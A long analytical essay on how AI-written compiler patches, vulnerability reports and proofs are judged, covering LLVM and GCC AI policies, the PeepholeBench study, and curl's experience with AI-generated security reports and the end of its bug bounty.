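Cognition has a stake in the rankings because it sells Devin and its own coding model, SWE-2. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score of 50.0 percent on FrontierCode 1.1 as within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at a much lower cost. Cognition also runs other companies' models inside Devin. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, says in Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 is the first model he would trust to run overnight.

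The published results don't seem to favor Cognition's product, SWE-2, which came third of the eight models on the old version and sixth on the new one. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2's lead over that model is about the same on both versions, 5.8 and 6.2 points. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to do well on the old tasks, we would expect the lead to shrink on the new version.

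Outsiders can't check much more than this. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data. This is sensible, but it hides the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists results for the earlier version, but they come from Cognition's leaderboard, not an independent rerun.

### Judging work that nobody will have to maintain

In METR's study, every model attempted the same issues in the same projects, so the mix of projects couldn't distort the comparison. The maintainers also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a researcher who sends AI patches to a live project uses unpaid review time that its maintainers didn't offer.

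Maintainers in controlled studies don't face the usual consequences of their decisions. If a patch they accept turns out to be faulty, no users will complain and nobody will have to repair it, which could make them more lenient than usual. They could also be stricter, because requesting changes doesn't commit them to a second round of review or risk driving away a useful contributor. Dividing by the acceptance rate for human patches corrects for either tendency only if that tendency affects human and AI work equally.

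Paying maintainers also changes how they review. Someone who earns an hourly rate and a bonus for good reviews probably reads more closely than a volunteer with a long queue. This makes the verdict better evidence about the code but a worse guide to what projects merge. It is also one reason METR's low acceptance rates don't contradict the much higher merge rates in live projects. In those projects, developers also choose the tasks, improve the work before submitting it, and often approve it themselves.

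Controlled studies could measure how often maintainers accept bad work, a rate missing from both live data and METR's study. Researchers could include patches with known faults and count how many the maintainers accept. This would put users at risk in a live project, but in a private copy the only cost would be paying the reviewers. Having two maintainers judge each patch separately would also show how much the verdicts depend on the reviewer. Controlled studies can't show whether code lasts, because the patches never reach users.

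## Getting AI-written code into compilers

A change to a widely used compiler can affect millions of people who have never heard of the project, whereas patches in a controlled study never reach users. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. If it mistranslates some pattern, any program containing that pattern may go wrong, even though the program's own code is correct. This error, called a miscompilation, can go unnoticed for a long time because programmers naturally look for a bug in their own code first.

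The two main open-source compiler projects are GCC and LLVM. Many of the changes they receive are optimisations, which make the compiler produce faster or smaller programs. An optimisation has to be correct, meaning the program still does the same thing, and it has to bring a benefit, which compiler developers call profitability. LLVM may reject a correct optimisation if it complicates the compiler without making programs meaningfully faster, according to *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

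Even small optimisations are risky. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) warned that changes to InstCombine, the part of LLVM that simplifies short sequences of instructions, are very easy to get wrong. LLVM contributors therefore use Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that code behaves consistently before and after a rewrite for every input. A proof is much stronger evidence than a few passing tests. But it covers only the example the contributor supplies, and the C++ code the contributor writes to recognise the pattern inside LLVM may apply the rewrite where the proof doesn't hold.

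### Sorting routines from AlphaDev

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that LLVM's standard C++ library now included sorting routines found by AlphaDev, an AI system that learned by trial and error. AlphaDev built each routine one processor instruction at a time and earned rewards for correct results and for speed. Engineers then translated the routines into C++. DeepMind reported that they were up to 70 percent faster on lists of five items. It also reported a gain of about 1.7 percent on lists of more than 250,000 items, because sorting a long list involves sorting many short ones.

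This work was unusually easy to check. If a routine only compares items and moves them, its behaviour depends only on their order. Five items have 541 possible orderings, counting ties, so a test can try every one, and anyone can time the routine. LLVM's reviewers could therefore establish that the routines worked without trusting AlphaDev or DeepMind.

### An LLVM optimisation written with Claude

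An optimisation that LLVM merged in June 2025 is closer to everyday compiler work. Willison (2025) describes in *llvm* how Alex Gaynor, an Anthropic employee, wrote it with Claude Code. The optimisation concerns division that rounds up, such as working out how many boxes of eight are needed for a number of items. A program can divide by 8 and add one if anything is left over, or it can add 7 first and then divide, which takes fewer steps. The shorter method fails if the addition overflows. In an 8-bit number, which can't exceed 255, 250 + 7 wraps round to 1, and the program would return 0 boxes instead of 32. The compiler can use the shorter method only when it can prove that the addition won't overflow.

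Gaynor noticed the missing optimisation while working with Claude on a library he maintains. He used Alive2 to confirm the rewrite was correct, then reported the omission to LLVM. He hadn't worked on compilers for years, and he worried about wasting maintainers' time with code he couldn't review properly. He gave Claude Code the test cases and asked it to write the optimisation. He then checked the code carefully, submitted it, and had Claude Code help with the changes LLVM's reviewers requested.

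Gaynor's employer benefits when Claude looks capable, but the merge still counts as independent acceptance if the LLVM reviewers who approved it had no such stake. The reviewers had a small change to read, a proof of the basic rewrite, and a contributor who could answer questions. One success can't show how often this approach works. Willison presented this one in answer to a public request for impressive examples, and nobody counted the failed attempts.

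### AI-assisted fixes in GCC

Christopher Albert has used AI tools for a longer series of changes to GCC, mostly to its Fortran compiler, gfortran. According to GCC Newspaper's *Policy on use of LLM tools and bug fixes* (2026), he published a list of his commits to GCC's main code in 2026, told the project's mailing list that he had some help from language models on all of them, and later made his whole workflow public. One of the commits, in a log from GCC (2025), corrects how gfortran copies nested data structures and adds a test to catch the bug if it returns.

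Jerry D (2026), a gfortran developer, defended this work on the mailing list. He said that people repeatedly directed the AI, and that several reviewers then tested the patches and discussed them by email and in a chat channel. In the same thread, Albert wrote that he had reviewed, tested and taken responsibility for every patch, and that he couldn't have fixed so many bugs at that quality and speed without AI.

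This is better evidence than a list of merges because the patches were tested by other people, who had no obvious stake in the AI tools. But "some help" could mean anything from a suggestion to a complete patch, so it isn't clear how much credit the models deserve. Albert had also kept his use of AI out of the public record because he feared that GCC would reject the patches, although he had been more open with the reviewers. A dataset like AIDev, which finds agents' work by its labels, would have missed these patches.

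### A compiler that nobody had to accept

In early 2026, Anthropic released a C compiler that Claude had written from scratch. *An LLM generated C compiler* (Jones, 2026) found that it handled correct programs well and that the resulting code worked in small tests, but that it was very poor at detecting errors in C programs. At least one of its optimisations did nothing, although the compiler contained code meant to perform it.

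A maintainer might catch an idle optimisation by asking for a measurement. But a new compiler has no existing project whose maintainers must agree to accept it. At roughly 100,000 lines, Anthropic's compiler is far larger than Gaynor's patch, but its size is better evidence of what a model can produce than of whether outsiders would rely on the result. Better evidence of that would be other projects using it to build the software they release, reporting its bugs, and finding somebody to fix them. Jones also points out that Anthropic released the code but not the prompts. He suspects that the prompts contained detailed instructions from somebody who knew a lot about compilers, in which case the compiler is partly that person's work.

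### What PeepholeBench asked agents to do

Xu and colleagues tested agents on small compiler optimisations more systematically. Their benchmark, PeepholeBench, uses 19 changes that people made to InstCombine after September 1, 2025, in response to 21 reported issues. For each change, an agent received a copy of LLVM from just before the human fix, the issue reports, any Alive2 examples they linked to, and parts of LLVM's contributor guide. It had two hours to write a general optimisation and tests for it. Each of four models made three attempts at every task.

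In one task, a program shifts the number 4, which is 100 in binary, to the right by *x* places and keeps only the last digit. The result is 1 only if *x* is 2, so the compiler can replace both steps with a check that *x* equals 2. The human developer's patch also covered a related case, where the program shifts 15, or 1111 in binary, and the last digit is 1 whenever *x* is less than 4. Codex's patch was correct but covered only the first case.

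LLVM's own tests for these changes compare the compiler's output with expected text. Xu and colleagues instead generated 18,673 variations of the test programs and checked the behaviour of the output. They used Alive2 to check for wrong code and llvm-mca to estimate how much work a processor would have to do.

| Model | Passed LLVM's tests | Never produced wrong or slower code | Also never slower than the human version |
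|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 68% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 63% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 54% | 19% |

The figures are shares of all attempts. The first and last columns look similar, but they often differ on individual patches. In one task, some agents' patches simplified the sum of eight copies of a one-bit number to zero. This is correct because a one-bit sum records only whether the total is odd, and eight copies always give an even total. These patches failed LLVM's test because it required the longer code that the human version produced. Xu and colleagues then submitted a change that put the better simplification first, and LLVM merged it.

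In another task, all three of Sonnet's patches passed LLVM's tests, but none performed as well as the human version. The optimisation was supposed to combine two comparisons into one. When the program already contained the needed comparison, Sonnet's version duplicated it, and no existing test covered that situation.

### Correct code against faster code

The first comparison left out test programs where the human patch itself produced wrong or slower code. Xu and colleagues made a second one that kept them:

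| Who wrote the patch | Output correct and no slower than the original | Output faster than before | Tasks with any wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 98.4% | 16.4% | 0 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 9.0% | 0 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7% | 16.5% | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 9.0% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.5% | 8.8% | 7 of 19 |

Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between correctness and profitability. Sonnet's patches were as safe as the human ones but sped up far fewer programs, while Gemini's sped up about as many programs as the human ones but were slightly less safe. Some trade-off is to be expected, because a patch that applies in more situations has more chances both to help and to go wrong. The evidence for it is fairly thin, however, since GPT-5.4 did worse than Gemini on both safety and profitability in this table.

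The percentages in the first column also combine slower output with wrong code, which are very different faults. Of the 288 human failures, 287 made the output slower, one was an optimisation that never settled on a final result, and none produced wrong code. Three of the four models produced wrong code in several tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had three attempts at each task while the humans are represented by one finished patch. Even so, a compiler maintainer would care much more about a single miscompilation than about many slightly slow programs.

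Most of the agents' failures were less serious. In 9 to 13 of the 19 tasks, depending on the model, at least one patch was too narrow, like the Codex patch that missed the second case. Agents also often mishandled a standard safeguard in InstCombine. A rewrite may save work by making an intermediate result unnecessary, but if another part of the program still needs that result, the compiler has to keep it and the rewrite only adds instructions. Occasionally a new rule and an old one kept undoing each other's changes, so the compiler ran forever.

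LLVM's maintainers had accepted all 19 human patches, yet nine of them made some of the generated programs slower, a mild form of false acceptance. Xu and colleagues suggest that few users notice such slowdowns, so they may not matter much in practice. But the slowdowns show that even experienced reviewers can miss a loss of speed in a change meant to improve it.

No maintainer reviewed the agents' patches, so the number LLVM would have merged is unknown. Reviewers might well have objected to the patches' length. The agents added an average of 27 to 44 net lines, depending on the model, compared with 18 for the human developers, and tended to add new rules instead of revising old ones. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects were more likely to accept performance fixes with a larger share of deletions. But as in METR's study, the agents had no feedback from reviewers, who could have asked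 for a broader rule or a missing safeguard.

### Why GCC declines most AI-written code

In April 2026, while people on the GCC mailing list were arguing about Albert's patches, GCC's steering committee approved a working group to draft a policy. According to GCC (2026), the project had begun to receive contributions made partly or wholly with language models, and contributors wanted to know whether this was allowed. The committee announced its decision on July 29, according to *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (lechynte, 2026).

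GCC's *AI Policy* rules out any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from AI-generated content. *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*, from It's FOSS, puts the threshold at about 15 lines of code or text, the point at which GNU's maintainer guidelines treat copyright as relevant. Several smaller changes by one person can add up to a significant one. Maintainers may accept shorter AI-written changes if the contributor labels them, and may accept AI-written test cases of any length. Contributors can also use AI to find bugs, analyse code or help review patches, as long as its output doesn't end up in the contribution.

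The main reason seems to be legal. GCC's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, and the project enforces this through copyright. Courts and copyright offices may not recognise copyright in code without a human author, so lechynte argues that accepting a lot of it could make the licence harder to enforce. Tests are exempt because a bad test is much easier to remove than bad code.

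Some GCC developers also had doubts about quality. Jerry D had started a mailing-list thread by asking about GCC's policy. In it, Albert argued that a blanket rule could deprive GCC of a way of working that had already produced good fixes, and that whoever submits a patch should be responsible for it. Richard Biener partly agreed, but answered that language models are convincing even when they are wrong, and that few people know some parts of GCC well enough to catch the errors. He wanted contributors to label AI-assisted patches, and found it hard to trust people in advance if they had no record in the project. Albert agreed that openness was needed and promised to label his future patches. Andrea Pinski thought that GCC should have rejected Albert's earlier patches and should now reject them because he had not disclosed the AI's role.

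### Why LLVM allows it

At the start of 2026, LLVM adopted an AI tool policy much closer to Albert's position. Contributors may use any tools they like, but they must review everything an AI writes before asking others to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions about the work and label contributions that contain a substantial amount of AI-generated content. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval. It also forbids using AI to fix issues that LLVM reserves as practice for newcomers, even if the fix is perfect.

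Under the policy, contributors must make sure copyright allows them to submit the code. Its main concern is reviewers' time. A contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it, and maintainers can label one that fails this standard "extractive". LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project had managed without a formal rule until language models increased the number of nuisance contributions during 2025.

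Some developers wanted a stricter rule. In the discussion of an earlier draft, Kleckner's *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* (2025), one participant argued for a complete ban because AI contributions had already taken too much of reviewers' time, and because neither the contributor nor the reviewer can know whether a model has reproduced code with an incompatible licence. Human contributors can copy code too, but this participant thought it reasonable to trust people, and not models, to avoid it. The licensing objection also applies to LLVM's final policy, because a contributor can't vouch for the origin of code if the model doesn't show where it came from.

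The same participant described how the label for extractive work could backfire. Suppose a company employee submits poor AI-written code, and two maintainers and a colleague of the employee are due to review it. One maintainer labels it extractive, and both maintainers move on to other work. The colleague, whose employer requires the use of AI tools, then approves the code, so it can be merged. It would have an approval from someone other than its author, even though both independent reviewers had declined to examine it.

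Others thought even the final proposal was too restrictive. In *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop*, one participant objected that it would shut out people who can't program but want to contribute with AI. The reply was that LLVM produces the code running on most of the world's computers, so quality has to come first. Another participant noted that LLVM had long discouraged automated bulk changes, including those made with a simple search-and-replace script.

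### LLVM's rules at the end of 2026

In October 2026, Nikita Popov proposed that LLVM forbid AI-generated communication, such as pull request descriptions, according to the newsletter LLVM Weekly (Bradbury 2026, *#666, October 5th 2026*). Supporters of such a rule had argued in 2025 that anyone who understands a change can describe it with little extra effort, so it is fair to ask contributors to do so in return for a reviewer's time. That reasoning holds even if models become excellent writers, because the aim is to check what the contributor understands.

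In November, Reid Kleckner suggested limiting how many open pull requests people without merge permission could have at once (Bradbury, 2026, *#671, November 9th 2026*). Later that month, Ramkumar Ramachandra proposed stronger wording on contributors' ability to explain their work and on their own learning, and other developers questioned how much agreement there had been on the communication rule (Bradbury, 2026, *#673, November 23rd 2026*).

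By early December, LLVM required people to write their own pull request descriptions and had tightened its rules on AI-generated text elsewhere. Bradbury (2026), in *#675, December 7th 2026*, also reports Kleckner's new proposal for a limit of three open pull requests, not counting drafts. Other projects can set similar limits through GitHub. None of these measures bans AI-written code from LLVM, but a limit would give newcomers less of reviewers' attention, and they would have to choose which changes to submit first.

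### The same optimisation, two different answers

Gaynor's patch wouldn't work in GCC without being rewritten, because the two compilers have different internal code. But suppose a contributor has an AI write equivalent versions of one optimisation for both projects, then checks each version thoroughly:

| Contribution | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lines of new AI-written optimisation code | Declines it | May accept it |
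| A 10-line AI-written fix, with a label | May accept it | May accept it |
| 60 lines of AI-written test cases, with a label | May accept them | May accept them |
| A patch that an agent submits without human approval | Declines it | Declines it |

In the first case, GCC's refusal would not be evidence of the code's quality, because GCC would reject good and bad work alike. The human patches in PeepholeBench give some idea of how much the rule could exclude. Not counting tests, 11 of the 19 added more than 15 lines, though three of them only just did. If an AI had written optimisations of the same length for GCC, the project would have had to reject most of those 11, however well they worked.

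Combining GCC and LLVM in one study would therefore mix differences in policy with differences in quality. The study would need to exclude work that a project's rules forbid, or at least count it separately. The AI-written changes that GCC allows will also tend to be short fixes and tests, so their acceptance rate won't be comparable with LLVM's rate for whole optimisations.

GCC's rule may also make the public record less accurate. A contributor who admits that an AI wrote a long patch can expect a refusal, but may get it merged by saying nothing. Albert had kept quiet for this reason even before the policy existed. In the debate that lechynte summarises, one experienced maintainer said that AI-written patches from newcomers are usually easy to recognise. A developer of systemd, a core part of most Linux systems, said that a competent programmer's work with the latest models is indistinguishable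 from human code. Both could be right, because maintainers notice the bad examples and can't count the good ones they missed. LLVM's contributors have less reason to hide that they used AI, though some may still fear that the label will make reviewers more suspicious.

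## Bug reports that maintainers must confirm

GCC refuses most AI-written code but lets contributors use AI to find bugs. It makes sense to treat the two differently, because a bug report is a claim about code the project already has. If someone reports that a certain input crashes a program, a maintainer can run the program on that input and see whether it crashes. The result doesn't depend on anyone's taste or plans, whereas the decision to merge a patch partly does.

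False reports can take much longer to settle than true ones, because a maintainer may have to show that no input triggers the bug, whereas one working input is enough to prove a true report. Suppose a reporter claims that attackers can overflow a C program's memory through strcpy, a function that copies text without checking that it fits. The maintainer has to trace every route by which text reaches that function and check that earlier code limits its length. Only someone who knows the program well can do this reliably, but a language model can write the claim in seconds.

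### From a report to a released fix

A statement that maintainers "accepted" a vulnerability report could refer to any of the last four stages below.

| Stage | What has happened | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Somebody claims that the code has a flaw | Whether the claim is true |
| Reproduced | A maintainer has triggered the behaviour | Whether an attacker could use it |
| Confirmed as a vulnerability | The project agrees that it is a security flaw | How to fix it |
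| Fixed | The project has merged a change that removes it | Whether the fix is complete |
| Released | Users can install a version with the fix | Whether they have installed it |

Whether a reported bug can be reproduced is mostly a question of fact, but maintainers' decision to confirm it also depends on which attacks the project means to defend against. They decide whether to merge the fix as they would any other change.

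One flaw in curl went through all five stages in a month. Curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated 30 billion installations. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for searching important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl keep using memory it had already freed, and the server could then fill that memory with data it chose. In the worst case, the server could run its own code on the user's machine.

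The report came with a complete environment for reproducing the attack. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes on his blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that the security team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it HIGH, the second most serious of four levels. The project brought its next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on October 14. It was only the third flaw since 2021 to get that rating, according to an earlier page of *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026).

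### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

Stenberg has written about AI-generated reports since January 2024, so curl's record covers nearly three years. The same small team made the decisions throughout, which makes them easier to compare, although the team's standards have changed.

From April 2019, curl offered a bounty, a cash reward for reporting a genuine vulnerability. Bounties attract what Stenberg, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, calls "luck seekers", who search the source code for suspicious patterns and report what they find without analysing it. They caused curl little trouble for years, but language models then made it easy to turn a guess into a long, convincing report. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes one of Stenberg's favourite examples. In May 2025, a reporter claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of the web protocol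 HTTP/3. Stenberg says that maintainers who question people who send such reports often get a chatbot's apologies in reply.

By July 2025, curl was getting about two security reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20 percent of that year's reports were AI slop, the maintainers' term for low-value AI-generated submissions, and that only about 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities. Roughly three-quarters were neither, so obvious AI slop can't fully explain the low share of genuine reports, though he suspected that AI had written some of the others too.

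Three or four members of the seven-person team worked on each report, spending half an hour to three hours each. A report could therefore take 1.5 to 12 hours of their combined time, and some of the team had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

AI tools were also starting to find real bugs. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 potential problems, many of them found with a tool from the company ZeroPath. The project merged about 50 fixes from that list, according to Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025). By mid-October, the team had worked through 809 potential issues from ZeroPath and another security company, Aisle. About 15 percent were real problems, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, which comes to roughly 120 fixes.

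Good and bad AI-assisted reports continued to arrive together. In one week in December 2025, two of the six new reports were plainly slop and one was a real vulnerability. It brought the number of vulnerabilities awaiting publication to three, all found with AI-powered tools, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* (2025). The maintainers had to read all six reports to find the real one.

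Curl's bug bounty ended on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called ending it an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project said in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems. Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. The move turned out to be a mistake, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again* that curl would return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards.

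### Better reports, and many more of them

After the return to HackerOne, slop stopped being a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that almost all involved AI, and that 15 to 16 percent identified genuine vulnerabilities. That percentage was at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Many of the other reports described real bugs that didn't threaten security.

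Because both the number of reports and the share confirmed rose, the number of real vulnerabilities rose much faster than either. Two reports a week with 5 percent confirmed is about one vulnerability every ten weeks. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). At seven reports a week with 15 percent confirmed, the project would confirm about one vulnerability a week. The actual rate was higher still, with 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 by November.

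The reports arrived unevenly. On one Thursday in May, 18 came in within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compared that with two months' worth of reports two years earlier. The maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports and have since changed how they assess them.

Since October 26, curl has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub. A report starts with the label ASSESS, which the maintainers then change to LOW, MEDIUM or NONE. NONE means the problem is at most an ordinary bug. Anyone can read the discussion, check the maintainers' reasons and object to the verdict, which makes curl's confirmations better evidence than before. Attackers can also read about minor flaws before users have a fix, a risk Stenberg accepts in return for more help with the work.

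### When a bug is not a vulnerability

Several AI companies have scanned curl or had it scanned, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a vulnerability. In May, someone with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had initially withheld from general release because it was good at finding security flaws, used it to scan curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations already explained in curl's documentation. The report also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

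A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg (2026) reported on it in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

The largest batch came from OSS Scanner on November 5, after a curl maintainer enrolled the project. An automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and the rest LOW.

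| Curl's verdict on OSS Scanner's 45 findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards. Its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Only 11 percent of the findings were vulnerabilities, a lower share than among curl's other reports in 2026, but 91 percent identified a real problem of some kind. Probably near 60 percent of the other reports did, since about 43 percent described ordinary bugs and roughly 15 percent described vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but that the scanner classified far too many of them as vulnerabilities.

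Curl had also decided to tighten its definition of a LOW vulnerability, because AI models kept finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use. The new standard is sensible, but the November share isn't fully comparable with the one from spring as a result. An overloaded team also has a reason to prefer the verdict "just a bug", which saves it from writing a security notice. Reporters can appeal if a project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, which provides some outside control.

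Counting findings also hides how much they differ in importance. Stenberg thought the November batch was so trivial that curl would reconsider taking part if later batches were similar. But in September the same service had found the HIGH flaw, which probably mattered more to users than all 45 later findings. In May, after the first Mythos scan, he had called the excitement about that model "primarily marketing". That was reasonable given one low-severity flaw in a heavily examined program, but the September discovery is strong evidence that Anthropic's tools can find serious problems in curl too.

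### How GitHub and Microsoft filtered their findings

Curl's maintainers did most of the sorting themselves, but in a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried to do more of it before contacting maintainers. MDASH uses teams of AI agents to look for flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the two companies cut thousands of raw findings down to 99, which they checked and sent privately to six open-source projects.

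According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific solution. The team sent a private report to the maintainers only after that.

The manual checks took about two days per project on average. If that means two eight-hour days of one person's work, the researchers spent about an hour on each report they sent. If all seven researchers worked for two days, they spent about seven hours on each. Either way, the filtering took less time than the maintainers would have needed to read all the findings. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program and one of the six projects, said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security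 report before starting on a fix. At half an hour each, 2,000 unfiltered findings would take the projects 1,000 hours to read, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports.

By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes. This is good evidence that at least 55 reports described something worth changing. The other 44 may include mistakes, disagreements and real flaws that maintainers had not yet had time to fix, so the share of correct reports could be from 56 to 100 percent.

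All six projects had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so their maintainers had a tie to the company whose reports they were judging. That could have made them quicker to respond or more polite about the results, but it seems unlikely to have made them change their own code to fix flaws that didn't exist.

### Accepting the fix is a separate decision

A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Fixes depend on maintainers, who have little time, and this is the main argument for sending a proposed fix with every report.

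A report can be right even if its proposed fix is wrong. At curl, a few of the patches included with OSS Scanner's findings were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems still had no fix when Stenberg described the results. The 55 fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot show that maintainers agreed there was something to fix, but not how many of those fixes used the suggested solution.

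Finding flaws and repairing them are separate abilities, so a study should measure them separately. Confirmed reports are evidence that a system can find flaws. Researchers would need different evidence that it can repair them: how many of its patches the maintainers merged, and how much the maintainers had to change those patches first.

Even the maintainers' own fix may be incomplete. According to Stenberg, whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers immediately use AI models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere and for gaps in the fixes. These researchers therefore test each fix again after release, and they benefit from finding it incomplete.

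### What to divide by

The same two programmes can look excellent or poor, depending on which numbers somebody chooses to report.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| OSS Scanner at curl: confirmed vulnerabilities, out of those claimed | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| OSS Scanner at curl: real problems, out of vulnerabilities claimed | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Pilot: reports fixed, out of reports sent | 55 of 99 (56%) |
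| Pilot: fixes released, out of reports sent | 14 of 99 (14%) |
| Pilot: reports fixed, out of at least 2,000 raw findings | Less than 3% |

The number of reports sent is the right denominator for a maintainer deciding whether the next report is worth reading. The number of raw findings is more relevant to how well the AI works without human help, but it includes duplicates, so dividing by it makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. Users benefit only from released fixes, but the share with a released fix starts low for any new programme and rises as projects publish new versions.

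Neither programme's figures are representative of AI bug-finding in general. Curl had already fixed hundreds of bugs found by earlier AI scans, so the easier ones were gone. A project that nobody had scanned would probably yield more serious flaws.

Aisle's work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person has found. This is better evidence that the company can find real flaws than a high success rate on a handful of reports, but it doesn't show how many findings the curl team had to reject. The earlier figure of 809 potential issues, from Aisle and ZeroPath together, gives some idea of how large that number can be.

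These rates also leave out the flaws a scan missed. In late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, one of them from the Mythos scan. Most of the other eleven were probably already in the code the model had examined. A tool can be right about nearly everything it reports and still miss most of the flaws, so a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a program is secure.

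### A bounty pays the finder, not the checker

Curl's bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities by July 2025, an average of about $1,100 each. It paid nothing to the people who checked the reports. Five percent of reports were genuine, so they had to examine an average of 20 to find one vulnerability. Even if only three people spent half an hour each on every report, finding one vulnerability took 30 hours of their combined time.

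The finder's costs are much lower. A person who cares only about the money should submit a report whenever the chance that it is genuine, multiplied by the reward, exceeds the cost of producing it. If an AI-written report costs $5 in time and computing and the reward is $1,100, it is worth submitting even if the chance that it is genuine is only about 1 in 220. At those odds, maintainers would spend 330 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability. Better AI could reduce or worsen this problem, since it makes reports more likely to be right but also lowers the cost of sending wrong ones.

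If a reporter had to pay a $50 deposit, refunded only if the report was genuine, the same report would be worth submitting only if it had at least a 1 in 21 chance of being right. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025, but thought it would be hostile in a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation for invalid reports, but this does little to deter someone who can open a new account.

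After curl ended its bounty, the slop disappeared within weeks and the share of genuine reports roughly tripled. AI models were also improving quickly at the time. When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April, people from more than 20 projects said they had seen the same trend towards more and better reports, so the improvement at curl probably had more to do with better tools than with the end of its bounty.

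But the improvement hadn't reached everyone. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described projects that received hundreds of reports at once, many from people who couldn't answer questions about them.

Ending the bounty doesn't seem to have driven away the people who find real flaws, as Stenberg had feared it might. Curl confirmed as many vulnerabilities in the first ten or eleven months of 2026 as the bounty had produced in more than six years. Some finders benefit even without a bounty, such as companies that sell or develop AI security tools and can advertise every CVE number they earn. Unlike an anonymous bounty hunter, such a company also has a reputation to lose if its findings turn out to be wrong.

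The GitHub and Microsoft pilot funded the checking instead. Its researchers had to discard false findings themselves, at no cost to the maintainers. A bounty programme could similarly pay reviewers for each report they settle, genuine or not, so that they have no financial reason to prefer either verdict.

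## Proofs accepted by checkers, libraries and mathematicians

A maintainer can sometimes settle a bug report by running a program once. A proof written in Lean can be almost as easy to settle, because Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step, either accepts or rejects the proof. But people also call a theorem "accepted" when maintainers add it to a shared library, or when mathematicians read and use it, and passing the kernel guarantees neither.

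| Accepted by | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the theorem the paper claims |
| Maintainers of a shared library such as Mathlib | The definitions and theorems are in a form that others can build on | Whether the result matters to research |
| Mathematicians who read, use and teach the result | People know why it is true and can apply the method elsewhere | Errors that every reader missed |

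### Certified in a day, explained later

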